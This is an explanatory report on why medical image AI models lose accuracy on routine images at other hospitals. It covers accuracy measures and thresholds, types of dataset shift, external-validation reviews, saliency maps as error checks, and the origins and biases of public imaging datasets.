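# Why medical image models lose accuracy on routine clinical images, and how to check for it

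## Accuracy measures and the ways new images can differ

Medical image models are programs that read X-rays, scans, retinal photographs, endoscopy pictures or microscope slides and estimate whether a disease is present. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of images that already have a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review that has not been peer reviewed, cites a count of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by June 2024, 723 of them for radiology. Only 33 of the 717 radiology devices with available documentation had been tested prospectively, meaning on patients who arrive after the test has begun.

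Medical image models often score well on the images their developers set aside for testing and worse at another hospital. The cause is called distribution shift, which means any systematic difference between the images, patients or labels in a model's training data and those in the data it is used on. Some shifts greatly reduce one accuracy measure and leave another unchanged, so readers need to know what a published figure measures before they can judge whether it will hold on new images.

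### From an image to a call

A classifier (a model that sorts images into classes) takes in pixel values and computes one number per class, in the simplest case one for "disease" and one for "no disease". A standard formula, the softmax, converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Someone must then choose a threshold, and the model reports a finding when the disease score is above it. For example, a score of 0.6 is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7 (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists).

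Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A department will set it low to rule a disease out and high to confirm a diagnosis before surgery. There is no special reason to use the common default of 0.5. RARE25 was a 2025 competition to detect early cancerous change (neoplasia) in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. One team needed a threshold of 0.0078 to catch 90% of the neoplasia images in its own validation set (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 papers that used public medical image datasets and found that roughly three quarters gave no rule for turning scores into decisions. Buyers can't always change the threshold on a commercial product.

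Models also differ in breadth. A specialist model handles one imaging type or a small set of findings, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays. A general model is a multimodal system that handles many kinds of images and text, not only medical ones. Developers pretrain a foundation model on a very large dataset and then adapt it to particular tasks. RETFound, pretrained on retinal images, is an example.

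### One table of 1,000 patients

Suppose a specialist model reads images from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The share of examined patients who have it, the prevalence, is 10%. At the chosen threshold the calls come out like this:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a finding | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Model reports nothing | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

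Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 0.90. Each measure uses only one column of the table, and neither depends on how many patients are in each column.

Positive predictive value runs along the top row. Of the 180 patients with a reported finding, 90 have the disease, which gives 0.50. For a doctor looking at a flagged image this is the number that counts, and many people find it surprisingly low for a model with two scores of 0.90. The reason is that one tenth of a large healthy group is as many people as nine tenths of a small diseased one. In general:

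predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Plain accuracy is the share of all calls that are right, here 900 of 1,000, or 0.90. A program that called every patient healthy would have the same accuracy. One RARE25 team's model had an accuracy of 97.25% on images the team had held out, but it found only about 66% of the neoplasia. About 95% of those images were normal, so a program that never reported neoplasia would have been about 95% accurate.

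AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table above is consistent with any AUC from 0.81 to 0.99. Its 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. In 72,900 of these pairs (90 × 810), the order is right because the diseased patient scored above the threshold and the healthy one below it. In 900 pairs (10 × 90), the order is wrong. In the remaining 16,200, both patients fall on the same side of the threshold, so the table does not show which one scored higher. A hospital also cannot work out from a published AUC how many patients the model will miss at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

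Calibration is the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present. Half of the 180 flagged patients are ill. If their average score is 0.5, the scores are calibrated for that group, but if it is 0.9, a doctor who reads the scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate how likely these patients are to be ill. AUC can't detect this error, since squaring every score would change the probabilities but keep the patients in the same order, leaving the AUC unchanged. Klontzas and colleagues warn that scores do not indicate the true likelihood of a diagnosis unless the model is well calibrated, and neural networks tend not to be after training.

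### Internal tests, external tests and routine images

An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training images. An external test uses images from a hospital or dataset that played no part in training. If developers split one hospital's archive at random, both parts share the same scanners, reporting habits and rules about who gets a scan. A model that depends on any of these will do equally well on both parts. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that developers also gradually fit the model to the test set if they return to it after each revision.

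External results are usually lower. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites a systematic review in which most deep learning algorithms for radiological diagnosis performed worse on external data. The gap can be wide even within one competition. In RARE25, a team from the University of Tokyo measured a mean AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation and 0.771 on a separate development set. The cross-validation was an internal test that used each fifth of the training images in turn as the test set.

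We can also separate routine images from curated ones. Routine images come from ordinary care and are not selected for quality, difficulty or diagnosis. Curated images are selected for one or more of these, and Castro and colleagues describe the effects of each kind of selection. Excluding noisy or badly exposed scans makes the set look as if it came from better equipment. Choosing cases by diagnosis changes how common the disease is in the set. Doing both at once, as benchmark builders often do, can create associations between image and diagnosis that don't exist in the clinic. Selection also happens without a curator. Dermatologists send a mole for biopsy only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-proven labels leaves out most of the moles a skin model would be given in practice.

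The images in an external test can still be curated. A model described as "externally validated" in an abstract has been tested on images from another hospital, but it may not have been tested on ordinary clinical images.

### Four things that can change between hospitals

Let X be the image, Y the label (diseased or not), and Z the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image records imperfectly. P(Y) is the probability of the label, and P(X | Z) is the probability of an image given the anatomy. Castro and colleagues sort dataset shifts by which of these probabilities differs between the training data and the place of use.

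**How the image looks, P(X | Z), changes.** The same chest looks different when imaged on a different machine. This is called acquisition shift, and a common example is a hospital replacing its scanner. *RadEdit* (2023) lists possible differences in resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the film. Images can also differ for reasons unrelated to the equipment. In RARE25, removing patients' identities left compression artefacts in some training images but in none of the test images.

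A change in image appearance can affect every accuracy measure, though often not all at once. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast cancer model's threshold on one manufacturer's mammography scanner and then ran the model on images from three others. The AUC stayed similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity at that threshold changed substantially. It did so again when they simulated a software update that only sharpened the images. If a new scanner raises all scores by a similar amount, the patients' ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, but healthy patients who used to score just below the threshold now score above it. A hospital can therefore get many false alarms from a model with a reassuring external AUC. If the new appearance hides or imitates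 disease, the ranking also gets worse and the AUC falls.

**The mix of patients can change, which changes P(Z).** A hospital with many younger patients may use a model trained on brain scans of mostly older people, whose brains differ in size and shape. Castro and colleagues call this population shift. They use a separate term, manifestation shift, for cases where the disease shows differently in the anatomy, so that P(Z | Y) changes.

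In theory, a pure population shift should do little harm, because if the right label for a given image is the same everywhere, a model that predicts well in one place will predict well in another. This requires a model flexible enough to have learned the relation between image and label, and training images that cover the kinds of patient it will meet. Its performance on other kinds of patient can't be guaranteed. Even when both conditions hold, sensitivity is an average over diseased patients, so if the new clinic sees more early and subtle disease, sensitivity and AUC will drop even though the model is no worse on any given image. Manifestation shift is harder to handle, because any correction requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.

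**Changes in disease prevalence, P(Y).** Pneumonia, for example, is more common in winter than in summer. In a pure prevalence shift, P(X | Y) stays fixed, meaning that diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before and only their proportions change. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC then stay the same, because sensitivity is computed only on diseased patients, specificity only on healthy ones, and AUC by comparing the two groups regardless of their sizes.

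Predictive value and calibration do change with prevalence. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies for regulatory approval commonly use about 50% prevalence to keep the number of patients manageable. The model in the table would have a predictive value of 0.90 in such a study, but 0.50 at a prevalence of 10%. If its scores were calibrated in the study, it would still give flagged patients an average probability of 0.9 at the lower prevalence, although only half of them would be ill.

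Godau and colleagues measured the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 image classification tasks, from colonoscopy to retinal photography. They tested each network on a set with equal numbers in each class, then on a second set, subsampled so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from the development figure by up to 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, by up to 0.46. The threshold that was best on the development data was no longer the best. AUC remained reliable. Subsampling changes only prevalence, so the results isolate its effect, but in real clinics a different prevalence usually comes with different patients.

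Papers disagree about what stays fixed when prevalence changes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) that preserves P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the image. That can't be right in general. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) ÷ P(X), so if images of each class look the same as before and the disease becomes rarer, an ambiguous image is less likely to come from a sick patient. Taken literally, the paper's definition wrongly implies that a change in prevalence does not affect calibration.

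**P(Y | X) changes when people label differently.** One eye clinic may refer patients with diabetic retinopathy from grade 2 upwards and another from grade 1, so a grade 1 photograph counts as healthy in the first clinic and diseased in the second. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. Their examples include hospitals that use different grading scales, and images labelled by trainees in one place and by senior radiologists in another. The meaning of a class can also change over time. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of "pneumonia", which covered a different set of illnesses once COVID-19 arrived.

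Annotation shift can change every measure in the table, including AUC, even though the model gives each image the same score as before. Adjusting the scores does not reliably fix this. Someone has to reconcile the labels or relabel at least some of the images.

In practice, these changes occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a model developed on research scans of mostly older patients from a 3 tesla MRI machine, then used in clinics with conventional 1.5 tesla scanners. The images, the patients' brains and the proportions of each tumour type all differ. It is hard to tell from the model's output which change is responsible, because a new scanner can shift the scores in much the same way as a rise in disease, or leave them nearly unchanged. On sets of 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues detected only 25% of scanner shifts by comparing the model's outputs with earlier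 ones, but at least 80% by comparing features that a trained network extracted from the images. The cause matters because recalibrating the scores, an easy and often effective response to a change in prevalence, assumes that nothing else has changed and can make calibration drastically worse when the scanner has changed.

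## How much accuracy falls in published external tests

Three systematic reviews have measured how much accuracy radiology models lose between internal and external tests. The typical loss was small, but a minority of models lost a great deal, and a hospital has little information to predict whether the model it is about to install will be one of them.

### Three reviews of external tests

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) on outside images. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell for 70 of the 86 algorithms studied (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of them and by at least 0.10, the review's cut-off for a substantial fall, for 21 (24%). A drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, doubles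 the number of pairs of diseased and healthy patients that a model ranks in the wrong order. *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* (Ridley) reports that 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and just under 5% gained 0.05 or more.

Yu and colleagues also looked for study characteristics associated with the size of the fall and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes them as saying that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions it came from had a significant effect. More varied training images ought to help, so this result is surprising. Yu and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect, because the 86 algorithms covered many body parts, diseases and performance measures.

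*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues in European Radiology, covered 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Only 109 had tested their model at an outside institution, and 77 of these gave directly comparable internal and external results. In those 77 studies, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. The fall was 10% or less in 60 of them. The 6% average combines several measures, because the review included models that outline organs as well as models that diagnose. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish poor external results, the true average fall is larger.

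The third review is newer and much smaller. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for diagnostic CT and MRI models from January 2022 to June 2025 with both kinds of result, and only six studies met their criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. They conclude that specificity suffers most, but their table gives this little support. Four of the six models have a specificity for both tests. It rose for two, fell by one percentage point for the third and by 24 points for the fourth.

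That fourth model was a winning entry from a 2022 competition to find neck fractures on CT. Harper and colleagues tested it on 100 scans from a trauma centre, half of them with a fracture. Sensitivity rose from 85% to 86%, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%, which means 30 false alarms instead of 6 for every 100 patients without a fracture. The review lists no AUC for this model, so the review's median fall in AUC leaves out the worst case. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a rival fracture model, reports that the competition model's AUC was 0.95 on the competition images and 0.85 at the trauma centre. Including those figures would make the median fall 0.04.

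Meta-analyses from 2026 in narrower fields report gaps of a similar size. In *Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms*, pooled sensitivity was 0.79 for models with only internal tests and 0.72 for models with external ones. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* reports pooled AUCs of 0.91 in internal tests and 0.88 in external ones, a difference that chance could explain. These comparisons are less direct than those in the three reviews, because the internal and external pools may contain different models. Newer models are not clearly better on external tests. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* plots results from 2019 to 2026, when internal AUCs rose slightly and external ones gradually fell.

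### Why an average can mislead

A hospital uses a particular model on its own patients, so its result may differ from the average. Accuracy fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies that Kelly and colleagues could compare, so a hospital that picked one of those models at random would have had a better than one in five chance of a fall that large.

The published figures may also overstate accuracy on routine images, because external test images can be easier. Yu and colleagues warn against taking a higher external score as proof that a model generalizes. In the study with the largest gain, the external set was a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. Text or markers on an image can also reveal the diagnosis.

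External test sets in mammography can differ greatly from daily practice. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues (2022), in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, found 13 studies that tested breast screening models on external examinations from real clinics. Eight included reader studies, in which radiologists read a small set of examinations that the researchers had enriched with cancers. These sets held between 122 and 500 examinations, of which 66 to 160 showed cancer. Those ranges mean that at least 13% of the examinations in every set showed cancer, far more than in a screening clinic. Only two of the 13 studies used consecutive examinations, or a random sample of them, from an entire screening population.

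External images are sometimes harder to read, which may explain part of a fall in accuracy. Radiology Business quotes an earlier review which found that internal tests overestimate accuracy for health professionals as well as for algorithms. The professionals weren't trained on the internal dataset, so part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the images. Having doctors read the same external images as the model helps to separate the effect of harder images from the model's own loss of accuracy.

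### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

A model can keep most of its AUC at a new hospital and still miss nearly every case of a disease. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): a convolutional network, which builds up its reading from small patches of the image, and a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another. They tested both on 21,834 held-out NIH images, 720 images from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of radiologists had labelled the external images, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

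The table gives the average AUC over the findings that could be scored at both sites. The NIH figures differ between the two rows because the rows cover different findings.

| External site | Findings | Convolutional network, NIH → external | Vision transformer, NIH → external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 8 | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.844 → 0.803 |
| Hanoi | 10 | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.817 → 0.886 |

On these numbers both networks travelled well. The rise in Hanoi may owe something to cleaner labels.

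The thresholds did much worse. For each finding, the researchers had chosen the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate set of NIH images, and they used the same threshold at the other hospitals. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, which means it detected one of the 121 images with edema. The transformer detected none. Yet the AUC for edema at Stanford was 0.83 for the convolutional network and 0.76 for the transformer. For an enlarged heart, the convolutional network's sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136, although its AUC was above 0.82.

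An invented example shows how this can happen. Four patients with edema score 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5, four without it score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model flags scores above 0.6. It catches three of the four cases and raises no false alarms. Of the 16 pairs of one patient with edema and one without, 15 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.94. If images from another hospital halve every score, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the model misses all four cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the original result.

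A ranking failure is harder to repair. If some healthy patients now score above some ill ones, any threshold low enough to catch those ill patients will also flag the healthy ones. The convolutional network had some of both problems at Stanford, where its AUC for edema was below the 0.91 it had reached at NIH. A new threshold set on labelled local images would recover much of the lost sensitivity, but with more false alarms than at NIH for the same sensitivity.

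The difference in prevalence can't explain the large drop in sensitivity. Edema was present in about 17% of the Stanford images and 2% of the NIH ones, but a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity. The model must have given the Stanford edema images lower scores than the NIH ones. Where Stanford's records gave these details, the patients were older and far more of the X-rays had been taken from front to back. Different people also decided what counted as edema in the two sets of images. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

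Sensitivity did not fall for every finding. The transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) rose from 0.495 to 0.700 at Stanford, which may well have increased false alarms.

A hospital that checked only whether the model's flags were correct could miss the loss of accuracy. At Stanford, 53% of the convolutional network's flags were correct across eight types of finding, up from 36% across twelve types at NIH. But the network missed 595 of the 849 findings at Stanford, or 70%, compared with about 55% at NIH.

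### Heatmaps and the model's confidence as warnings

Developers often offer a saliency map as a safeguard. This is a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed most to the score, and developers hope a doctor will distrust a finding when the highlighted area makes no anatomical sense. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps help identify errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's weight inside the chest by the chest's share of the image area.

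They then built an error detector on NIH images from two signs of the model's confidence: how far a score lay from the threshold, and how little it changed when they mirrored the image. Adding the map measure never raised the detector's AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for both networks at every site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it lowered the AUC from 0.669 to 0.646. Maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common with wrong flags at NIH but more common with correct ones in Hanoi, so the detector weighted them in the wrong direction there.

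This makes sense because a confident false alarm comes from image features that the network scores as strong evidence for a disease that isn't there, and those features lie in the chest, just as they would in a real case. The convolutional network's map only breaks the score down by location, so it can't provide an independent check on that score.

Confidence was a better guide than the map measure, though only a modest one. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while selecting by the map measure cut it only to 50%. Confidence worked least well at Stanford, the hospital where the thresholds had failed. Its AUC for telling missed findings from true negatives was 0.697 at Stanford and 0.830 at NIH for the convolutional network, and 0.585 and 0.817 for the transformer.

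The study tested only one way of summarising a map and included no radiologists, so heatmaps might still help doctors in ways this measure doesn't capture. The maps did help somewhat with missed findings when the detector was refitted on labelled Stanford images, but the paper suggests that a hospital would do better to use such labels to set its thresholds.

### Questions to ask of an external result

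Readers can't tell from the word "validation" which hospitals a study's images came from. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, found that deep learning imaging studies use the term in different ways, and Chapagai and colleagues use it for the NIH images on which they set their thresholds. Of the 25 mammography papers that Anderson and colleagues examined in detail, 12 had split a single dataset into training and test images. Testing at one outside hospital is much better, but *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) calls a single external study a snapshot of one place, period and population. It also argues that there is no scientific basis for declaring a model validated because its AUC passes a target such as 0.8.

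Readers should then find out how the researchers chose the patients and what they counted as a correct answer. In the neck fracture test, half the patients had a fracture because the researchers had picked equal numbers with and without one. The sensitivity of 86% was per patient, so a scan counted as caught if the model flagged any fractured vertebra. *SpineMAE* reports a sensitivity of only 58% per vertebra.

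The reported sensitivity and specificity also depend on how the researchers chose the threshold. If they kept the one from the training hospital, the figures show what a new hospital might see on the first day. If they picked the best threshold for the external images, the figures show how the model might perform after local tuning.

The width of the confidence interval depends mostly on the number of diseased patients for sensitivity and the number of healthy patients for specificity. In an external test, either number can be small even when the total is large. The neck fracture model's specificity of 70% comes from 50 healthy patients, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Stanford's 720 X-rays included 16 with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A model that detected 12 of them would have a sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 90%.

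## Checking where the images came from

A test result is easier to judge when the reader knows who the patients were. Papers often leave this out, but many use the same public collections, whose origins are documented. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) lists more than 1,000 open medical image datasets released between 2000 and 2025. Researchers repeatedly use a small number of them. Four of the best-known chest X-ray collections each come from a single hospital.

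### The main public collections

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the three American chest X-ray collections in the table below. The PadChest figures come from *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The mammography counts come from *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They include only images and examinations with labels usable in that study, so the full collections may be larger. The retinal figures come from *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

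| Collection | Source | Size | Patients or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, US, 1992–2015 | 112,120 X-rays, 30,805 patients | Research patients; 1% over 80 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US, 2002–2017 | 223,648 X-rays, 64,740 patients | Hospital patients; 16% over 80, under 1% below 20 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, US, 2011–2016 | 371,858 X-rays, 65,079 patients | Emergency and intensive care; 68% white where recorded |
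| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,861 X-rays, 67,625 patients | Hospital patients |
| EMBED | US | 267,807 mammograms | Labelled for breast density |
| OPTIMAM | UK | 47,853 breast examinations | 3% with cancer |
| CBIS-DDSM | US | 1,566 breast examinations | Scanned film; 48% with cancer |
| VinDr-Mammo | Vietnam | 5,000 breast examinations | Half read as normal |
| INbreast | Portugal | 108 breast examinations | |
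| EyePACS | US | 88,702 retinal photographs | Diabetic eye disease |
| APTOS 2019 | India | 5,590 retinal photographs | Diabetic eye disease and healthy eyes |

Another chest X-ray collection, VinDr-CXR, comes from Vietnam. The 3,000 Hanoi X-rays in the test by Chapagai and colleagues belong to it.

The NIH collection is an odd stand-in for ordinary care, because the NIH Clinical Center does not offer routine diagnosis and treatment. It admits patients because they have an illness that the institutes are studying.

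### How concentrated the sources are

To find out where American training patients come from, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed 74 papers from 2015 to 2019 that had used US patients to train deep learning models for diagnostic tasks. In 56 of these, they could identify the state for at least one group of patients. California supplied patients to 22 studies, Massachusetts to 15, New York to 14 and Pennsylvania to five, while 34 states did not appear. According to Stanford HAI, which published the findings, 71% of the studies with a known location used patients from at least one of the top three states, and about 60% used patients only from those states.

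These are counts of studies, so they don't support the summary's claim that the "vast majority" of the data came from three states. There were also 23 multistate groups of patients, which may include people from the missing 34 states. Published research contains little information about the private images companies use to train their products.

Khan and colleagues reviewed eye image datasets worldwide and found 94 that anyone could download, with 507,724 images in total. Three datasets held more than half of the images. Europe supplied 34 of the datasets, Asia 25, North America 16 and sub-Saharan Africa one. They found none from 172 countries, which are home to 45% of the world's population.

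Newer counts are similar, though China now has a larger share. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) found public abdominal CT datasets from 18 countries, about 75% of them from the US, Canada and Europe. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 192 datasets used to validate eye products on sale in Europe, Australia and the US. The US supplied 39 and China 27. A quarter (48) came from low- and middle-income countries, but most of those were from China and India. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a 2026 review of medical AI in general, found no patient groups from low-income countries among the 164 studies that gave a location.

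### What a narrow collection leaves out

Gaps in age are the easiest to see. CheXpert has few X-rays of children and the NIH collection has few of very old patients, which matters to hospitals that want to use a chest X-ray model on those groups. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports that children are scarce across public collections in general.

Whole diseases can be missing too. Public eye datasets concentrate on diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, which together caused about 15% of the world's blindness in 2015. Khan and colleagues found only four datasets for cataract, one for trachoma and three for refractive errors, although these three conditions together caused 53%. This is partly because doctors routinely photograph the retina for the first three diseases and have less need of images for the others.

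The equipment used to make public images can also differ from what clinics use. In public competitions for medical imaging AI, MRI is 4.4 times as common as in American practice, and ultrasound is about a sixth as common, according to *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025). The mammograms in CBIS-DDSM were scanned from film, which clinics with digital mammography no longer use.

These gaps matter more when datasets are reused, because the same omissions then affect many papers. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging*, a review of models for dementia and cognitive impairment, found that 17 of the 30 studies with public data used the same collection, ADNI. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* found that most mammography studies relied on North American and European collections, chiefly DDSM or its successor CBIS-DDSM,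 MIAS and INbreast. When researchers keep adopting methods that scored well on the same test images, a whole field can gradually fit its methods to those images, much as a single developer can. INbreast has only 108 examinations, so a few patients can change which model ranks first.

### Uneven errors across patient groups

A model may make more mistakes on a group of patients if the collection has few of them or if doctors treated them differently. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network on each of the three American chest X-ray collections and on all three combined. They measured the share of patients with a finding whom the model labelled "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR this share was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest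 shares in CheXpert and in the combined data. In the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest shares, perhaps because the groups were small.

The groups in which the model missed more disease mostly had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both kinds of error, so the model must be biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

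In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) accept that such a bias may exist but argue that the experiment can't show where it comes from. One possible source is differences in age and health between the groups. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A difference in prevalence alone would not change the share of disease that is missed, but a network can probably tell something about age from an X-ray, so it may learn that young patients are usually healthy and give them higher "no finding" scores. With one threshold for everybody, this produces more missed disease and fewer false alarms among the young, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Developers can correct this effect by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds.

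The other possible source is the labels. If doctors overlook disease more often in some patients, those patients will be labelled healthy in the training data, and the only real remedy is to label the images again. The test images came from the same pool, so a model that had learned the doctors' mistakes would agree with the test labels and look fair, while a model that correctly found the overlooked disease would be scored as wrong. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) was a second critique, and Seyyed-Kalantari's group replied to both.

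The critics are right that this design can't show the cause, but missed disease matters to patients whatever the cause. The choice of measure also affects which group appears worse off. In an invented example, a model reads images from 100 young patients, 20 of them ill, and 100 old patients, 80 of them ill. It misses 8 of the ill young patients (40%) and 16 of the ill old ones (20%), and it correctly clears 76 healthy young patients and 15 healthy old ones. By the share of ill patients missed, the model does worse on the young. Yet a "no finding" result is wrong for only 8 of 84 young patients (10%), compared with 16 of 31 old ones (52%). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own data, where a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger patients.

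Newer models also have accuracy gaps between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the rate of missed disease in MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Differences in health between the two age groups could again explain part of this gap. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023), which used a single dataset, found that a glaucoma model made uneven errors for women and people under 60.

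A buyer should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity by age and sex at the threshold the product will use, along with the number of diseased patients in each group. These figures are much more convincing if the labels don't depend on the original doctor's report.

### Four checks, in order

The first step is to trace each image to its source, including the hospital, the years, and any collection it passed through. This can be hard. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which brought together 1,034 datasets of 3D scans, uses the term "limited provenance" where the original publication contains too little information to reconstruct an image's history in detail. Two datasets with different names may also contain the same patients. Khan and colleagues excluded 11 eye datasets because they were derived from others on their list.

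The next check is for overlap between training and test images. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, finds exact copies. Finding resized or recompressed copies requires comparing the images themselves. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) merged 29 public skin datasets and removed duplicates, leaving 1,135,082 unique images. Nguyen and colleagues left out one of the two sites in a mammography collection from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) because that site overlaps with EMBED.

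Foundation models need an extra check because their pretraining data may include the test images. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, on NIH images. Its training data included RSNA's pneumonia collection, among others. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) lists RSNA's pneumonia labels among the extra labels available for NIH images, so MedCLIP's training data may well have included some of the test X-rays.

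The next check is whether any patient has images in both the training and test sets. MIMIC-CXR has almost six X-rays per patient, and two X-rays of one person show the same anatomy, implants and often the same disease. If developers randomly put 80% of all images into training, and a patient with six images has one in the test set, the chance that none of the other five is in training is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Developers avoid this overlap by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did. Khan and colleagues found 15 eye datasets that came already divided into training or test images, all without information on whether the division was by patient. Splitting by patient also relies on correct records. In PadChest, Pedersen and colleagues found duplicate images, patients with conflicting sexes and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

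The last check is to compare the test patients with the hospital's own. *Machine learning for medical imaging* argues that test data must match the population a model will serve, whereas researchers commonly test on a random part of the pool that supplied their training data. A hospital can start by comparing age, sex, reason for the examination and route of referral. If a study reports sensitivity by age, the hospital can estimate the model's overall sensitivity for its own patients by weighting each age group's figure by that group's share of its diseased patients. A model that detects 90% of disease in patients under 80 and 70% in patients 80 or older has an overall sensitivity of about 90% when 1% of the diseased patients are in the older group, but 80% when half of them are.

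Datasets often lack information about the patients. Khan and colleagues found no demographic data for 74% of eye datasets, and among the 192 datasets behind commercial eye products, only about half included age or sex. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance only for patients who went to intensive care, so any comparison by race leaves out about 100,000 X-rays of people seen only in the emergency department.

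### Models that transfer from a narrow source

A model trained on images from one or a few institutions can still work elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues' networks were trained only on NIH images and ranked patients in Hanoi well. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between the number of training institutions and how much accuracy fell.

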